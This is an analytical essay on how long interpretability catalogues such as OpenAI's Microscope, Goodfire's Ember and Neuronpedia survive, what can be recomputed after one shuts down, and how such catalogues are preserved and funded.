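The first of OpenAI's three reasons for building the site was speed. Anyone could already make the images with Lucid, an open-source software library that OpenAI helped maintain, but doing so was tedious. Microscope cut the wait from minutes to seconds. OpenAI said this quick feedback had been essential in discovering unexpected features such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond where a finely detailed area of an image meets a smooth one.

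The other two reasons were to give every neuron a link and to share the results of a long computation.

These purposes require a catalogue to last for different lengths of time. Quick browsing matters only while someone is studying the network, and a researcher who has saved the images she needs won't have to generate them again if the site closes. But if a paper identifies a neuron by its Microscope address, that address has to work for as long as people read the paper. OpenAI seems to have had this in mind, because it wrote on the site that the main value lay in "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison. In the launch post, however, it did not commit to hosting the site for any length of time or name anyone who would take over.

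OpenAI was also vague about what the first edition contained. Its post gives the number of networks as eight at the start and nine near the end. InfoQ repeated the figure of eight, and VentureBeat repeated nine. The discrepancy is minor, but it would have been easy to resolve if OpenAI had published a dated list of contents with each edition, as FlyBase does with its releases. Readers can't tell from the announcement whether a particular network was in Microscope from the beginning.

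### Microscope after 2020

OpenAI planned to add more networks and techniques "in the coming months", but its launch post doesn't record which ones it added or when it last changed the site. In August 2026 the post still contained the original plan and had no closure notice, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an end to updates elsewhere. It is therefore unclear when or why updates stopped, and whether OpenAI has withdrawn the site.

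The unchanged post is weak evidence that Microscope survives, because companies rarely correct old announcements. Later papers add a little indirect evidence. Bozoukov, who studied InceptionV1 in 2025, cites Microscope but links to the launch post rather than to a neuron's page. This shows that a researcher working on the same network five years later still thought the site worth citing, but not that he could use it.

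Bozoukov also suggests building dashboards that show all of the network's features at once. Even a working copy of Microscope wouldn't fully meet this need, because it shows single neurons and he studied features that an SAE had extracted from them. A catalogue can therefore become incomplete even when the network doesn't change, because researchers may start dividing the network into different parts.

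*ConceptTracer* (2026) presents a tool for finding which concepts individual neurons respond to. It describes Neuronpedia, a site mostly devoted to SAE features, as the only application its authors know of for exploring a network's representations interactively. This suggests that Microscope had become less prominent by then, though the authors may have missed it or may not count a collection of ready-made images as interactive.

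Interest in single neurons could return. Nick Cammarata, who contributed to Microscope and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in 2026 that researchers had misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated patterns. He attributes the mixing in early "model organisms", OpenAI's term for Microscope's vision networks, to ordinary and mostly fixable causes, and thinks most neurons in large language models have one main function. The blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work solid but overstated in some ways. If Cammarata is right, pages on individual neurons would be more useful in 2026 than they seemed a few years earlier. An operator who deletes a catalogue when few people visit it could easily misjudge its future value.

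### Goodfire's Ember

Goodfire, founded in 2024, opened its first public catalogue that September. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a chat page that combined a small version of Llama, Meta's language model, with an SAE. Visitors could see which features had influenced an answer, turn them up or down and compare the new answer with the original.

In December 2024 Goodfire followed this with Ember, which let programmers do the same things from their own code through an API. Ember covered two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Customers could search for features by topic, measure how active they were in a text, or change them to steer the model.

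Steering lets users test a catalogue entry, which a fixed page doesn't allow. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes asking the model about the Andromeda galaxy while strengthening a feature meant to make it talk like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4 the answer contained a few touches of pirate speech, and at around 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, but at 1 many were wrong. Photographs or passages that activate a feature suggest what it represents. Steering also tests whether changing the feature changes what the model does, and it can reveal side effects that the feature's label doesn't cover.

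Each such test requires someone to run the model. Contrary Research's profile of Goodfire for investors lists Ember's prices as $0.35 per million tokens (words or short pieces of text) for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger one. Each organization could process at most 50,000 tokens a minute. An organization that used the larger model continuously at this limit for 30 days would have paid about $4,100. Goodfire may have agreed to higher limits with some customers, but at the published rates it would have needed many heavy users to earn much. It also had to keep hardware ready for both models.

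In February 2026 Goodfire announced, in a one-sentence notice on at least two of its research pages, that its SAE demo interface and API "have been deprecated". In software, this usually means that the maker advises against using something and no longer supports it, although it may keep running for a while. The notice gives no reason or shutdown date. Goodfire announced in the same month that it had raised $150 million, so it probably could have afforded to keep supporting them. By July 2026 the company was promoting a platform called Silico, which it describes as a way to see what a model has learned and correct unwanted behaviour.

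Goodfire had also released the SAEs themselves on Hugging Face, a website for sharing trained models, through *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, dated 10 January 2025. In September 2026 both were still on Goodfire's list there, last updated on 11 January 2025. The smaller one had 58 downloads in the month before August 2026. Some may have been automated, but the files seem to have had at least a few users after the API was deprecated.

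The SAE files let users calculate how active a feature is in a sentence, but they don't include Ember's descriptions of what the features represent. Goodfire's page for the smaller SAE refers readers to Ember for those descriptions. Unless Goodfire has published them elsewhere, users may have lost access to them.

Goodfire produced its early feature labels by giving Claude, Anthropic's language model, examples of text that activated a feature and asking what they had in common. Others can produce replacement labels the same way, and Neuronpedia has added automatic labels for the larger SAE. But a new label may differ from the original. If a researcher reported results for a feature that Goodfire called "sarcasm" and didn't record its number, nobody can be sure of finding that feature again.

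From the start, Goodfire withheld features it considered harmful, such as those connected with graphic descriptions of crimes. It invited safety researchers, who have particular reason to study these features, to request them by e-mail. It reported removing about 30% of features from the smaller SAE and 3.5% from the larger, including "dead" features that never became active.

### OpenAI's GPT-2 viewer and Neuroscope

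In May 2023 OpenAI published an interactive paper cataloguing written explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2. Willison's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how OpenAI used GPT-4, a much newer language model, to produce the explanations, then grouped similar ones and asked GPT-4 to name each group.

The evidence is better for the accompanying code than for the viewer. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded in September 2024 that OpenAI had created the code's public repository on 8 May 2023 and last changed it on 6 March 2024. OpenAI is therefore known to have maintained the code for about ten months, though it may have made changes after September 2024.

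Users had trouble well before then. One complained in an online discussion that the demonstration notebooks (documents that combine instructions with runnable code) didn't work at all, and that six reported problems had been open since May. Another had tried to work out from the code how OpenAI had extracted the neurons, and found only a link to data on a server in Microsoft's cloud. By September 2024 the repository had 15 open reports. Some of these could be questions or requests rather than faults, but OpenAI evidently wasn't clearing them as fast as users added them.

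The code is unlikely to disappear, because by then people had made 113 linked copies of the repository on GitHub. The data are more vulnerable because the repository, at 199 kilobytes, is far too small to hold explanations for all of GPT-2's neurons. If the cloud server that holds the data closed and nobody had saved its contents, the copied code would refer to files that no longer existed.

In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) explains that he started the website Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 with OpenAI's data and code for the smallest version of GPT-2. He combined them with data from Neuroscope, a website by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that showed the passages of text that most activated each neuron in several language models. The current state of both Neuroscope and OpenAI's viewer is unconfirmed.

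Lin copied the data to build something with them, and this also left a second copy of the material elsewhere. Copying for reuse may preserve a catalogue more dependably than waiting for a closure notice, which neither OpenAI nor an individual researcher is obliged to issue. But it preserves only what the people reusing it find useful, in whatever form suits their project.

### MIT's Network Dissection pages

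The longest-lasting of these cases is also the simplest. Network Dissection is a method that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 2017 for labelling the units of a vision network. It uses images in which people have marked and named colours, textures, objects and other concepts. For each unit, a program finds the areas of the images where the unit is strongly active, and compares them with the areas marked for each concept. The score is

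IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

where IoU stands for "intersection over union". The unit receives the label of the concept with the highest score. Suppose that a unit is active over 100 pixels, that people have marked 100 pixels as sky, and that 8 pixels are in both areas. The two areas together cover 192 pixels, so the score is 8/192, or about 0.042.

MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, hosts a results page for the 96 units in one network's first layer. Only 13 of them reached the page's threshold of 0.04, and these covered seven concepts. Unit 66 matched "red" with a score of 0.11, and unit 11 matched "veined" with the same score. The other units also have labels, often "chequered" or "striped", but many of their scores are only 0.01 or 0.02. Readers can use the scores to judge which labels to distrust. These results remain useful even if nobody runs the program again, unlike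 the GPT-2 notebooks, which have to run to be of any use.

This page was still readable in May 2026. It is undated, but if it went online with the method, it is about nine years old. It consists of labels, scores and unit numbers calculated once. Hosting it presumably costs very little, since the laboratory doesn't need to keep a neural network running or handle accounts and payments.

This catalogue has a different kind of host from Ember and also needs less upkeep, so comparing the two can't show whether universities look after catalogues better than companies do. Goodfire's SAE files, which also need little upkeep, were still listed after the company had deprecated its service. Running costs could explain this at least as well as the type of operator could. The page is also only one of those MIT published, and others could have broken links or missing images.

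### The five cases compared

"Unconfirmed" in this table means that there is no good recent evidence either way.

| Catalogue | Operator | Launch | Last known update | Present state | What is still downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection pages | MIT CSAIL | About 2017 | Undated | At least one page readable in May 2026, apparently frozen | The labels and scores on that page |
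| Microscope | OpenAI | April 2020 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; no closure notice in the launch post in August 2026 | Unconfirmed; OpenAI released the images for reuse in 2020 |
| GPT-2 neuron viewer | OpenAI | May 2023 | March 2024 for the code, as recorded that September | Unconfirmed | Code widely copied by 2024; original data unconfirmed |
| Neuroscope | Neel Nanda | By summer 2023 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Original files unconfirmed; Neuronpedia took in some of the data |
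| Ember | Goodfire | December 2024 | Deprecation notice, February 2026 | Public demo and API deprecated | Two SAEs listed in September 2026, without Ember's labels or the features that Goodfire removed |

### Why these cases give no survival rate

Attwood and colleagues had a list of 326 databases from 1997 and could check what had become of each. Interpretability has no comparable list, so the table includes only cases that people wrote about and probably omits most catalogues that disappeared quietly.

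The set of five cases could also easily have been different. Willison (2024) describes another OpenAI tool, released in June 2024, for browsing some of the 16 million features the company had found in GPT-4. There is no principled reason to leave it out, and adding it would change any percentage calculated from the five cases.

Even for these five catalogues, the range of possible survival rates is too wide to be useful. One is reachable, one is deprecated and three are unconfirmed, so the rate could be between 20% and 80%, depending on how many of the three still work. Better information would narrow this range, but five catalogues would still be a small sample. They were also not chosen at random. Even if they had been, and three had survived, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all catalogues that have survived would run from about 15% to 95%.

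A survival rate would also need a single definition of survival. Ember counts as lost if "catalogue" means the service, but as partly preserved if it means the set of features. The Network Dissection pages count as alive on the evidence of a single page. Biologists' follow-up counts have the same problem, but with a sample of hundreds, researchers can apply one rule to every database and report how much the result depends on that rule.

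A better study would start with every catalogue whose web address appears in interpretability papers from, say, 2017 to 2024. Researchers would try each address repeatedly, look for the date of the last change, and separately check whether the underlying files can be downloaded. The field is small enough that one person could probably do this in a few weeks.

### Whether "short-lived" is a fair description

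Ember was short-lived, but a substantial minority of biological databases last no longer. Its deprecation notice came 14 months after launch. A biological database has about a 6% chance of disappearing in its first 14 months at the 5% yearly loss calculated from the 1997 list, and about a 15% chance at the 13% yearly loss implied by Dowding and colleagues' count of databases with no recent activity.

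One early failure among five catalogues is even less surprising. If each had a 6% chance of stopping within 14 months, the chance of at least one stopping would be about 26%. At 15% each, it would be more than half. These percentages apply to a random sample, but Ember is discussed here partly because it closed, so its early failure means even less than they suggest.

If each catalogue in the group had a constant 5% chance of being lost each year after its launch date in the table, the expected number of losses by October 2026 would be about one. Ember is the only known loss. If Microscope had also gone, the total would be two, and two or more losses would occur in nearly three out of ten such groups. If all three unconfirmed sites had gone, the total would be four. Chance would produce that many losses less than 1% of the time, so it would be fair to say that interpretability catalogues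 disappear faster than biological ones.

The comparison is probably slightly biased against the interpretability catalogues, because the table covers them from launch, whereas many biological databases had already survived their early years before anyone counted them.

The case is stronger if "short-lived" refers to maintenance, though only two of the five catalogues have a dated sign that it stopped or slowed. OpenAI's last recorded change to the GPT-2 code came after 10 months, and Goodfire deprecated Ember after 14 months. Both periods are much shorter than the five years within which nearly half of Dowding and colleagues' databases became inactive. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but companies replace their language models every few months and customers want tools for the new ones. This gives operators a reason to move on that curators of a fruit fly database don't have, because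 the species stays the same.

Ending updates also harms some of these catalogues less than it would harm FlyBase. MIT can leave its page unchanged for years because the network it describes is finished. The GPT-2 code did need repairs, because a notebook that doesn't run is useless even if the explanations are accurate. Ember needed both repairs and constant computing power. Of the known cases, those that depended on running software were the first to stop working for users.

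## What can be recovered after a catalogue stops

Anyone with the network and suitable software can recreate most of a neuron catalogue, whereas a gene database would be expensive to redo. OpenAI claims that unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector (4b:373) with a window detector (4b:237). We can use this claim to test what a reader could still check if the Microscope catalogue were gone.

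### Checking the car detector without Microscope

The launch post presents the claim as something a researcher might speculate, but OpenAI's researchers had already published it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car detector in layer 4c that responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. It links to the three units in the claim and to another input, 4b:491, which the post leaves out.

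Readers most need the exact weights, because a unit's number identifies nothing without them. Suppose someone swapped units 446 and 447, along with every weight leading into and out of them. The network would classify all photographs exactly as before, but the car detector, previously unit 447, would now be unit 446. Training produces one of these equivalent orders by chance, so a retrained InceptionV1 might well contain a car detector, but almost certainly at a different number.

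The layer names and unit numbering also have to match. *Zoom In* uses "mixed4c" for the layer that the post calls 4c. Bozoukov explains that the network joins the outputs of each layer's parallel branches end to end, so unit 447 is the same neuron only if the reader's software joins them in the same order. Software usually counts from zero, so a reader who counts from one will land on the neighbouring unit.

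The reader needs the same image collection, ImageNet, to find the photographs that activate the unit most. She also needs visualization code and its settings to make the optimized image. The settings include the starting noise, the number and size of the steps, and the pixel scaling.

She can then test the first half of the claim by generating an image for 4c:447 and looking at the photographs that activate it. These should include some that activate it only moderately, since the top few can miss a second thing the neuron responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in a later layer, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

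The second half of the claim is about connections, which she can read from the weights. In this kind of network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The earlier neuron excites the later one where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative. If the claim is right, the grid from the wheel detector to 4c:447 should have its positive weights near the bottom, and the grid from the window detector should have them near the top.

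Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands such a circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. The reader could set the weights from the wheel detector to zero and show the network the same cars again. If 4c:447 relies on wheels, its activation should fall. A reader who has the weights can therefore check the claim more thoroughly than a visitor to the original site could, because Microscope's ready-made images didn't allow this test.

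### What a computer can't bring back

| Part of the catalogue | Can someone recompute it? | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between units | Yes | The exact weights |
| Photographs that activate a unit most | Yes | The weights and the same image collection |
| An optimized image of the unit | Yes, but it will probably look slightly different | The weights, code and settings |
| The exact image that a paper cited | Rarely | A saved copy, or identical code, settings and starting noise |
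| Names such as "wheel detector" | No | A saved copy, or a person to choose new names |
| Researchers' discussion of the unit | No | A saved copy |

*CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a student project from about October 2021, gives an idea of how closely a new image can match an old one. The student wrote a short program to remake Microscope's image of unit 4 in one layer of VGG19, another vision network. The result was "Not identical, but clearly the same feature". The program scaled the pixels with a function written for a different network, which may explain part of the difference. An image like this is good enough to check what a unit responds to, but not to check a paper's remark about a detail in the corner of the original picture.

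The names are harder to replace because they record somebody's judgement. Olah and colleagues say they spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. The appendix to the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron that responds to turtle shells, as expected, but also to fretted instruments. A program can regenerate the pictures for that neuron, but the next person to look at them may not notice the instruments. A language model could write new names, as with Ember's labels, but a reader couldn't learn from them what "wheel detector" meant in an older paper.

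### How Lucid stopped working

OpenAI made all of Microscope's visualizations with Lucid, so Lucid is the obvious program for remaking them. Google released it with notebooks that ran in Colab, its service for running code in a web browser. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* said readers could reproduce its images by clicking a button, with "no setup required".

The notebooks need version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. After Colab made version 2 the default, users could switch back by adding a line given in the Lucid library's documentation. Colab removed support for version 1 on 11 August 2022, according to Google's release notes, so the line no longer helped. Lucid's repository dates from January 2018, so the notebooks worked in Colab for about four and a half years at most.

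This could happen without any change to Lucid's code. Volunteers maintained the library and warned that they could offer little technical support. Ecosyste.ms recorded in January 2025 that they had last changed it in February 2023 and that its GitHub repository was archived (read-only). Meanwhile, Colab kept changing, and by August 2025 it ran Python 3.12 and TensorFlow 2.19. A determined reader can probably still run Lucid on their own computer by installing old versions of the software it needs, but this gets harder every year. The student had a similar problem with another tutorial, because they couldn't install the old version of a library it needed.

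Other people have adapted the method to newer software, as Lucid's open licence allows. *Lucent* is an independent version for PyTorch, the main alternative to TensorFlow. It loads a trained InceptionV1 and identifies units by layer and number. Its introductory example draws "mixed4a:476", so a reader who types "mixed4c:447" should get the car detector if the weights are the ones OpenAI used. Bozoukov used Lucent in 2025 to study layers 4a to 4e, which include every unit in the claim. He found that the optimized images for these layers were often too abstract to interpret alone, so he relied on ImageNet photographs to interpret them.

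Lucent could fail in the same way as Lucid. Its makers describe it as "pre-alpha", an early stage of development, and its last recorded change was in March 2025. But the basic method is simple enough to rewrite, as the student's 50 lines of code show. The weights matter more than any particular program because a reader can't recreate them this way.

### Two rebuilt catalogues

In mid-2026 Akanksha Devkar published the Inception V1 Microscope, which covers 5,804 neurons, on Hugging Face. Its dataset has about 63,800 rows, consistent with one optimized image and ten ImageNet photographs per neuron. The pages are designed to show which area of each photograph activates the neuron.

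Making such a catalogue takes little computing power. The student's program took about a minute to make an image on a laptop without a graphics processor. At that speed, one image for each of the 5,804 neurons would take about four days. Better images need more steps, and finding the top photographs means running the network on all of ImageNet, but one person can do both.

The second rebuild covers a different network, a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text. *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* describes up to 100 photographs for each of 2,560 neurons, along with images made with Lucid. Each photograph's file name gives the activation strength and the photograph's position in ImageNet, so a user can check an entry by running the network on the same photograph.

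The instructions in the published copy of the CLIP dataset contain a web address with "your-username" where the owner's name should be, and the online viewer has crashed, so visitors see only a preview. Users can work around both problems by downloading the files.

Old links to Microscope don't lead to either rebuild, and only OpenAI could redirect them because it controls the original domain. But even a dead link can help a reader look for the same unit elsewhere. One in *Zoom In*, for example, ends with the name of the network, the layer (mixed3b_0) and the unit number (379).

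Old neuron numbers may not identify the same neurons in a rebuilt catalogue. Devkar's pages identify neurons by layer and number, starting with number 0 in the layer conv2d0. If Devkar used the same version of InceptionV1 as OpenAI and kept the order, unit 447 of layer 4c will be the same neuron. A reader can check this by comparing a few pages with images in old papers. The CLIP dataset numbers its neurons from 0 to 2,559 and gives the layer as "Image encoder blocks", so a reader with an old reference to a CLIP neuron would have to work out which layer that label means before trusting the number.

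A smaller site by Youngjin Shin, also called *Feature Visualization*, lets visitors explore more than 1,500 InceptionV1 units. With three such projects, people will probably be able to look up 4c:447 for years, whatever OpenAI does with Microscope. That depends on the popularity of InceptionV1, and nobody might rebuild a catalogue of a network that few people study.

### Why a gene database is harder to replace

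If every copy of FlyBase's entries were lost, curators would have to go through the 87,000 source papers again. This would cost about $19 million at Karp's estimate of $219 per article. That estimate comes from a database on a bacterium, and FlyBase doesn't curate every paper in full, so the true cost could be very different.

A complete copy of the data would avoid most of this cost, but it would immediately start to go out of date. Phoenix estimates that 4,000 new Arabidopsis articles appear each year, so a copy of TAIR frozen for five years would lack the findings of about 20,000 articles. Most of its entries would still be correct. But if a gene had no recorded function, a reader couldn't tell whether researchers had failed to find one or had found it after the copy was made.

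For InceptionV1, by contrast, saving the weights, images and labels once would preserve nearly everything of value.

### How often links in papers fail

Even when the data survive, the links in papers may not lead to them. In *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, Macgregor and Davidson (2026) gathered past and present addresses of European research repositories from several registries and the Internet Archive, then searched a large collection of scholarly works for links to them. Over a fifth of the repositories were dead. About 12,000 works cited or used material at roughly 19,000 addresses that no longer worked, and some recent papers cited addresses that had already stopped working.

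This is more than three times the 6.2% of data repositories that Strecker and colleagues found had closed, but the samples and definitions differ. Macgregor and Davidson also count "zombie" repositories, which reopen at a new address without properly redirecting visitors from the old one. The difference between a closed repository and a zombie matters to a librarian, but someone who follows an old link from a paper gets an error message in both cases.

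Repositories seem only slightly more dependable than ordinary websites, which is surprising. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) quotes a finding that a quarter of the web pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 are no longer accessible. The figure for repositories covers a different period, so the comparison is loose.

A link can also work but lead to something different from what the author saw. The largest studies of this problem are about ten years old. *The digital scholar reference rot and link decorations* (Social Science Space, 2015) describes a study that collected more than 3.5 million science, technology and medicine articles from 1997 to 2012 and tested over a million of their links to web pages. One in five articles had at least one link that no longer led to the original content. This figure is fairly low only because many articles had no links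 to web pages. Among those that did, more than 70% were affected, according to *One in five online scholarly articles affected by 'reference rot'* (2015).

The researchers then compared pages with their earlier content and reported on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog that 75% of the web content cited in papers from 2012 had changed by August 2015. Some of these changes may have been trivial, such as a new menu, but a catalogue can change in more important ways. If its operator remade the image of 4c:447 with new settings, every old link would still open, and readers would have no reason to suspect that the cited image was gone.

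The choice of host seems to matter a lot. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) checked links to code and data in papers from 2017 to 2022 and found that 9.4% were broken. The share was 32.6% for temporary file-sharing drives and 11.8% for personal home pages. The overall share fell from 29.8% for papers published in 2017 and 22.6% for 2018 to 5.2% for 2019, and stayed at about 5% or below for later years. Steady decay wouldn't produce such a sudden drop between 2018 and 2019, so researchers may have switched to better hosts around then.

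### Safeguards and what each one prevents

A DOI lets the link in a paper stay the same when a file moves, as long as whoever holds the file updates its location in the DOI system. *Zoom In* has a DOI, but its links to 4c:447 and the other car units are ordinary addresses on a Google storage server. A DOI doesn't store the file, so it helps only if a repository keeps it. For a neuron catalogue, the deposit should include the weights, layer names, settings and human labels as well as the pictures. Without the weights, a reader could look at the old images but couldn't test a claim about them.

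Versioned exports, which are complete copies of a catalogue labelled with a date or number, help readers notice changes. Researchers can cite the edition they used, and readers can compare it with the current one. TAIR's quarterly files serve this purpose, and the data exports of the neuron catalogue Neuronpedia can too. This works only if the owner keeps the old editions available instead of overwriting them.

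Static pages, which a server sends ready-made, protect against software failure. The *Feature Visualization* appendix is static and was still readable in 2026, about nine years after it came out. Shin's playground needs a script to fetch its content, so a copy saved before the script finishes shows only the word "loading" in place of the pictures.

For the same reason, static pages are easier for web archives to save. An archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine can copy a public page without the owner's help, but it may have missed the page or saved it at the wrong time. In an early test that Macgregor and Davidson cite, the Wayback Machine could retrieve only about 53% of lost references, though it has improved since. An author can avoid this problem by archiving a page when citing it and giving the date and archived address next to the original link. The 3.5-million-article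 study recommended this practice, which would have helped its own readers, because the University of Edinburgh's data service now directs people to archived versions of the project's website from before March 2022.

An open licence lets volunteers republish a catalogue if its owner disappears. Without permission to copy, they may have the files but no right to publish them. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI made Microscope's images available for reuse, but the example photographs are harder to release for reuse. The CLIP dataset follows ImageNet's licence terms, which the dataset's maker can't loosen. A catalogue can reduce this problem by also listing each photograph's position in ImageNet and its activation, as the CLIP dataset's file names do. Anyone with lawful access to ImageNet can then find the photographs.

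Naming a successor protects a catalogue against abandonment. Someone has to renew the domain, hold the passwords and answer requests to correct the data, and a successor who has agreed to this in advance can start before the site goes offline. The agreement should also cover the old web addresses, because without redirects, existing links will break even if the handover succeeds.

Certification through CoreTrustSeal, an international scheme, addresses the risk that the repository itself will fail. Reviewers assess a repository's funding, staff, technical practices and plans for keeping its data accessible, including if it closes. A certificate makes a repository a safer choice but can't guarantee its income. A catalogue's owner can reduce the remaining risk by depositing copies in two repositories. If each had an independent 20% chance of disappearing, the chance of losing both would be 4%.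 Two repositories that depend on the same funder offer much less protection, because a single budget cut could close both.

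## Who could maintain interpretability catalogues

An old catalogue of a neural network may not be worth maintaining. InceptionV1 won the ImageNet contest in 2014, and most interpretability researchers now study language models.

### Whether old catalogues deserve upkeep

The argument against maintaining a catalogue is that the models it covers are soon out of date. Neuronpedia, the site for SAE features, had data on 11 models in March 2025, according to Lin. By October 2026 it listed 40, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 that Google and Alibaba had released in the meantime. Money spent on pages about an old vision network can't be spent on these newer models. Anyone who needs an old entry can also recreate it, as Devkar did for 5,804 neurons.

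People still read papers about a model after interest in it has faded. Olah and colleagues refer to neurons by number, so a reader who wants to check their claims in 2035 will need access to those same neurons.

Researchers also still study some old networks. In 2025, Bozoukov investigated whether each of the parallel branches in a layer of InceptionV1 specializes in one kind of feature, a question the original project had left open. He found that one type of branch has mostly animal features in layers 4b to 4e, while another has many colour features in 4d. He built on a 2024 study in which another researcher used SAEs to find curve detectors that the original project had missed.

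However, Bozoukov could do all this without a maintained Microscope. He needed the weights, the ImageNet photographs and a program to make the images. His paper is good evidence for preserving the materials behind a catalogue, but much weaker evidence for paying someone to update the catalogue.

That entries can be remade is also a poor reason to delete them, because storing them is usually cheaper still. Let *R* be what it costs one researcher to remake the entries she needs, *n* the number of researchers who need them each year, and *h* the yearly cost of hosting the old files. Keeping the files saves money if

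*n* × *R* > *h*

If remaking a set of pages takes work worth $800 and hosting them costs $100 a year, hosting is worthwhile if it saves one researcher that work every eight years. These figures are invented, but hosting static images costs so little that the conclusion would hold even if the figures were very different. It might not hold for a catalogue that has to keep a large model running.

Outsiders can't remake the catalogue entries for closed models. Bozoukov cites an SAE that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million features, of which only about 12 million ever became active. Anthropic hasn't released that model's weights, so if it withdrew the features it has published, nobody else could compute them again. The catalogues most in need of preservation are therefore probably those of closed models.

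### When freezing is enough

A frozen copy of a catalogue is enough if the model it covers is final, nobody is still correcting the labels, and readers can get what they need from files. MIT's Network Dissection page meets all these conditions. A catalogue needs active maintenance if it is meant to cover new models, if researchers are still revising its labels, or if visitors use it to run their own text through a model.

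The conditions can hold for only some of a catalogue's entries. Neuronpedia still offers GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, alongside models from 2026. It could freeze the GPT-2 pages and have its staff work on the rest.

When to do so depends on how much people use the live functions. Maintenance is worth its price as long as

*V*ₘ − *V*_f > *C*ₘ − *C*_f

where *V* is the yearly value to users and *C* the yearly cost, for a maintained (*m*) and a frozen (*f*) version. Suppose that live tests on an old model cost $2,000 a year more than static pages, and that each test is worth $50 to the person who runs it. The tests pay for themselves above 40 a year. If people run 320 tests this year and the number halves every year, the time to freeze comes after three years. Static pages that cost $100 a year and are worth $10 a visit would need only ten visits a year, so they could remain worthwhile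 for much longer.

An operator can also prepare for a freeze while the service is still running. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) explains that the site saves the results of searches and steering experiments to show them again without using a graphics processor. A copy of those results would still be readable after the processors were gone, but visitors couldn't try new sentences.

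### AI laboratories and interpretability companies

The laboratory that trained a model is well placed to maintain a catalogue of its features, because it has the weights, the hardware and the people who understand the results. It also gains from publishing, because outsiders find mistakes and build on the work. However, its interest tends to fade when it trains the next model. OpenAI could easily have afforded to guarantee Microscope for ten years, but it did not.

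A laboratory also has a conflict of interest. It decides which features appear in the catalogue, which outsiders use partly to check its claims about its own model. A laboratory can have good reasons to leave features out, as Goodfire did with those it considered harmful. But readers can't tell from a gap in the numbering whether the missing feature was dangerous, embarrassing to the laboratory or never active.

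Interpretability companies have less reason to protect a particular model's reputation, but they need customers, and customers want tools for current models. Goodfire deprecated Ember when it could probably have afforded to keep it, so a grant for upkeep might not have changed the decision.

Laboratories seem willing to let someone else host their results. Of the nine releases featured on Neuronpedia's home page, five come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme and two from Google DeepMind. Once a laboratory has handed over its data, the catalogue no longer depends on the laboratory staying interested.

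### Neuronpedia's finances

Neuronpedia is the clearest example of what it costs a nonprofit to maintain an interpretability catalogue. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the site in 2023 as a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. He paid for it with a three-month charitable grant and his own money.

In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and turned the site into a service for researchers who use SAEs. He said his inspiration was the databases of genes, proteins and diseases that biomedical researchers share. On Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, he asked for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year.

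| Item | Lin's figure | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 a year | $90,000 |
| Servers and databases | $3,000 to $5,000 a month | $36,000 to $60,000 |
| Contractors and other help | $3,000 a month | $36,000 |
| Living costs | $5,000 to $7,000 a month | $60,000 to $84,000 |
| Total | | $222,000 to $270,000 |

The request gives the period as February 2023 to February 2024, but this must be a mistake for February 2024 to February 2025. Neuronpedia didn't exist until the summer of 2023, and Lin wrote on the same page that his earlier funding had run out on 9 February 2024.

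Taxes and living costs, which together amount to one person's salary, make up about two thirds of the budget, and servers about a fifth. Most of the money would have gone on staff, as it does at UniProt, even though a computer generates nearly all of Neuronpedia's entries.

The budget was also for a small operation. Lin hosted data for the smallest version of GPT-2, which could more or less run without graphics processors. He did all the programming, design and repairs himself and worked more than 70 hours a week. He called $250,000 close to the minimum and said $500,000 would be ideal. With 40 models on the site, some far larger, running it in 2026 probably costs well above the 2024 request.

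Lin received $2,500 in total through Manifund, according to the transaction record on his profile there. Austin Chen, a grantmaker on the site, gave it in 2023 as a reward for the game Lin had already built. The later request for $250,000 raised nothing on Manifund. Lin again paid the bills himself until the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety work, gave him a grant.

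Neuronpedia's position has improved since then. Decode Research now builds and operates it, with Ashgro Inc. as its fiscal sponsor. The site lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters, without giving amounts. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced new tools as recently as 15 October 2026.

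As a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro can receive grants and do the accounts, so a small team doesn't have to set up its own charity, but Decode Research still has to find the money. Small donors seem unlikely to supply much of it. *Decode*, the project's donation page, shows a message from one donor, David Chanin, who has also put several of his own SAEs on Neuronpedia.

Support from any one foundation may not last. Lin thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund in March 2025. The fund recommended about $34 million in grants that year, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists most of them. Seven other projects on the list receive money through Ashgro, but Decode Research isn't on it. Decode Research may not have applied, or the fund may have left its grant off the list.

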